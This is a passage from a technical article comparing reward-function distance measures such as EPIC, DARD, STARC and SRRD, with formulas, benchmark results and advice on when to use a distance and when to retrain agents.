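A simpler measure sums each reward separately over every recorded trajectory and correlates the two sets of returns. It needs no canonical form, and in the maze it also separated the good rewards from the bad ones, but it was more sensitive to coverage. With random moves, the distances were 0.02 for the preference reward and 0.55 for the states-only adversarial reward. With expert moves, they were 0.36 and 0.52.

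Comparing rewards by the correlation between their returns can also fail when trajectories start in different states, because shaping subtracts the starting state's potential from the return. If we give half the starting states a potential of 1,000 under both rewards, this term dominates the returns and they correlate almost perfectly. If we use +1,000 for one reward and −1,000 for the other, the correlation approaches −1. In a simple task where a point moves along a line from random positions, Gleave and colleagues measured a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards.

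Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, use the order of the returns instead of their sizes. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where P counts the pairs of trajectories that both rankings put in the same order, Q counts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and X and Y count the pairs tied in only one ranking or only the other. It runs from −1 to 1. For trajectories that end in A, B and C, the rewards in the three-state example agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is 1/3. One of the rankings can come from a person, so the coefficient doesn't require a true reward. In a study with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners, seeing it raised the rate at which they picked a reward that trained a good agent by 41%. Shaping leaves the coefficient unchanged only if the trajectories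 share the same distribution of starting states.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used this coefficient where training took too much compute. They argue that it tests how a reward ranks all trajectories, while an agent's score reflects only the ones the reward ranks highest. However, the coefficient covers only the trajectories in the test set. Without ties, it equals twice the accuracy on unseen comparisons, minus 1. The learned reward for the robot arm that spun instead of reaching its target had a test accuracy of 96.6%, which corresponds to a coefficient of 0.93.

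### DARD and the problem of impossible moves

EPIC's canonical form averages the reward over moves from a state s to randomly drawn states, most of which the agent couldn't reach in one step. The true reward is a formula, so it gives sensible values even for impossible moves, such as a robot crossing a room instantly. A neural network trained on real behaviour has no such moves in its training data, so its output for them could be anything.

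Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, therefore draw the next states from a transition model, which predicts what each action does. Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance, or DARD, uses the canonical form

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is a state that can follow s and S″ is one that can follow s′. The last term can still pair states that don't follow each other, but they are at least close together. The rest of the calculation is the same as for EPIC.

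Both measures were tested on the Reacher arm and on a task where an agent has to avoid bouncing balls. The table gives the Reacher results with coverage from random moves, averaged over five seeds.

| Reward | DARD | EPIC | True return of a new agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped true reward | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Shaped true reward, with noise on impossible moves | 0 | 0.53 | 83.4 |
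| Regression | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
| Preference comparisons | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

EPIC rated the preference reward as slightly closer to the true reward than the regression reward, although the agent trained on the preference reward did far worse. Training the regression network on the kinds of impossible moves that EPIC uses reduced its EPIC distance to 0.027, which is strong evidence that those moves caused the misleading ranking.

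DARD ordered the two learned rewards correctly, but it would be hard to predict from distances of 0.050 and 0.064 that one agent will earn 82 and the other 33. The preference reward may also have been roughly right but hard to optimise, which no distance would measure. When all the moves available from a state earn nearly the same reward, as with small time steps and a smooth reward, DARD mostly measures noise in the network. Wulfe and colleagues found this in the same maze where EPIC had done well.

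DARD needs a transition model, though a learned one worked nearly as well as the real one in most tests. It also assumes that the environment's dynamics stay the same, so it loses much of EPIC's claimed ability to cover unseen environments. The noisy reward in the third row is harmless while the moves it affects are impossible, but if a new door made some of them possible, EPIC's larger distance would be correct.

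### STARC and bounds in both directions

Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), proposed by Skalse and colleagues, also measures distance relative to a particular environment, and it ignores one more kind of difference between rewards. Suppose a risky action gives a reward of 11 or −10 with equal probability. The average is 0.5, so giving 0.5 for either outcome leaves every policy's expected return unchanged. STARC treats the two reward functions as equivalent as long as the odds stay the same, whereas EPIC treats them as different.

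STARC is a family of measures. The version they recommend for large worlds starts by choosing any fixed policy π, such as random behaviour, and replaces each reward with

E[R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)],

where V is the return that π expects from a state and the average is over the states that action a can lead to. The result is how much better the action is than what π would do on average. The designer then divides each converted reward by its overall size and measures the distance between the two.

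In the three-state world with every state reachable, the STARC distance, halved to put it on EPIC's scale, is 0.5, the same as EPIC. If A becomes unreachable, only B and C count, the two rewards are exact opposites, and the halved STARC distance rises to 1. EPIC with uniform coverage of all three states stays at 0.5. The gap widens if A is worth 100 under both rewards, because the agreement about A then dominates the correlation and EPIC falls to 0.009. The agent will still choose the worse of B and C when it can't reach A.

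This is essentially why Skalse and colleagues object to EPIC's regret bound. It limits the loss relative to the size of the reward, which can be huge even if the agent's choices make little difference to its return. They compare the loss with the gap between the best and worst possible returns, and prove two results for any STARC measure in a finite world:

- If the learned reward prefers policy 2 to policy 1, switching from 1 to 2 loses at most U × gap × distance of true return, for some constant U.
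- There is always a pair of policies for which such a switch loses at least L × gap × distance, for some constant L above 0.

A distance of 0 therefore means that the two rewards rank all policies identically, and any positive distance means that some switch between policies does harm. EPIC provably satisfies neither condition. The harmful switch needn't involve the best policy. If A is reachable, an agent that fully optimises the learned reward still goes to A, and the loss appears only if training moves the agent from B to C and stops there.

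Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in random worlds with 32 states and four actions. The correlation between distance and the loss of an optimal agent was 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD, and 0.86 for STARC. Changing how STARC measured size and distance raised its correlation to 0.87. The rewards were randomly generated, so the test doesn't show how STARC performs on a neural network's mistakes.

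A designer can estimate STARC distances without a transition model by trying actions and observing the results, but the estimates can be poor in large environments. On the Reacher arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped version of it was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2, although the actual distance is 0. A random reward scored 1.38 and the reversed reward 1.71. The estimates ranked the three rewards correctly, but a designer who saw only the 0.90 would have wrongly rejected the shaped reward.

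### When most moves are missing

Sometimes rewards are known only for recorded moves, which can leave out most combinations of start and end state. In a ten-by-ten grid, for example, there are 10,000 such combinations, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) show that these gaps can make EPIC's canonical reward vary with shaping. They shaped a reward at random 1,000 times in a world with eight states and calculated the canonical reward for one move, which should always be the same. It was the same when every move was recorded, but its standard deviation was 2.8 when about a third of the moves were missing and 7.4 when about three quarters were missing.

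The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) averages mainly over states that follow one another in the recordings, then adds four terms to cancel the shaping potentials that remain. If the recordings include nearly all the moves between successive states, SRRD's worst-case error from leftover shaping is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's.

In a 20-by-20 grid, SRRD needed far fewer moves than EPIC or DARD to recognise shaped copies of a reward. The researchers also used each distance to guess which agent had produced a reward, by finding the most similar rewards from known agents. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 tests and than DARD in 24. But they didn't train agents on the rewards and compare their returns, so there is no direct evidence yet that SRRD predicts performance.

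They left STARC out of their experiments because it needs the expected return V for each reward, which usually takes many iterations to compute. They argue that this defeats the purpose of avoiding policy training. The criticism is partly right for simulated robots, where every learned reward would need its own network to estimate V. Still, estimating the return of a fixed policy is easier than finding the best policy, because it requires no exploration. On a grid, the extra computation is negligible.

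SRRD is most useful when only recorded rewards are available. In a typical preference benchmark, the designer can compute both rewards for any transition, so no values are missing. The difficulty there is that the network's outputs are unreliable for unfamiliar transitions, which is the problem DARD addresses.

### Choosing between a distance and retraining

There is little recent evidence that EPIC distance predicts an agent's score. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examined rewards that language models wrote as code and revised based on the trained agents' behavior. The rank correlation between a reward's EPIC distance from the environment's reward and the agent's score was −0.08 across ten robot-arm tasks and +0.08 across four other simulated robot tasks. Both correlations would be clearly negative if smaller distances went with better scores.

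This study took its coverage only from competent policies, and similarly narrow coverage made Mirage look perfect. Most of the rewards were also fairly close to the environment's own, at distances of about 0.2 to 0.45, compared with 0.65 to 0.74 for random rewards. The result is therefore a good reason not to use EPIC to choose between decent rewards, though EPIC may still be able to identify very bad ones.

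Distances also don't measure how easily agents learn from a reward. In the bouncing-balls task, agents trained on the true reward earned 9.6 and agents trained on a shaped version earned 12.0, although the distance between the two rewards is 0.

On a small grid, the designer can calculate both the best policy for the learned reward and the exact STARC distance in each test world. The policy's return shows how the reward's mistakes affect performance in that world, and the distance reveals mistakes that the best policy avoids. EPIC is worth adding if the reward may be used in worlds with different rules, provided the learner has seen enough kinds of moves for its reward estimates to be meaningful.

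For a simulated robot, a distance is better suited to screening learned rewards. A designer with 50 of them can discard those about as far from the true reward as a random reward is, then retrain agents on the rest. The designer should also calculate the distance for a shaped copy of the true reward and for the true reward's reverse, since the Reacher estimates show that distances may not span the full range from 0 to the maximum in practice. A constant reward can't serve as a reference point because its correlation with anything is undefined. Reporting how well agents perform requires retraining. The survey by Yu and colleagues notes that researchers often combine the two kinds of evaluation, and *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports EPIC distances alongside the learning curves of trained agents.

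The two tests are most informative when their results conflict. If the distance is small but the new agent fails where an agent trained on the true reward succeeds, the designer should recalculate the distance using the failed agent's moves. An agent trained on Mirage would head for the misleading spot, so its moves would cover what the expert's moves missed. If the distance is large but the agent does well, the rewards probably differ on choices the agent never faces in this world. The designer can look for the moves where the canonical rewards differ most and build a test world in which those moves matter.
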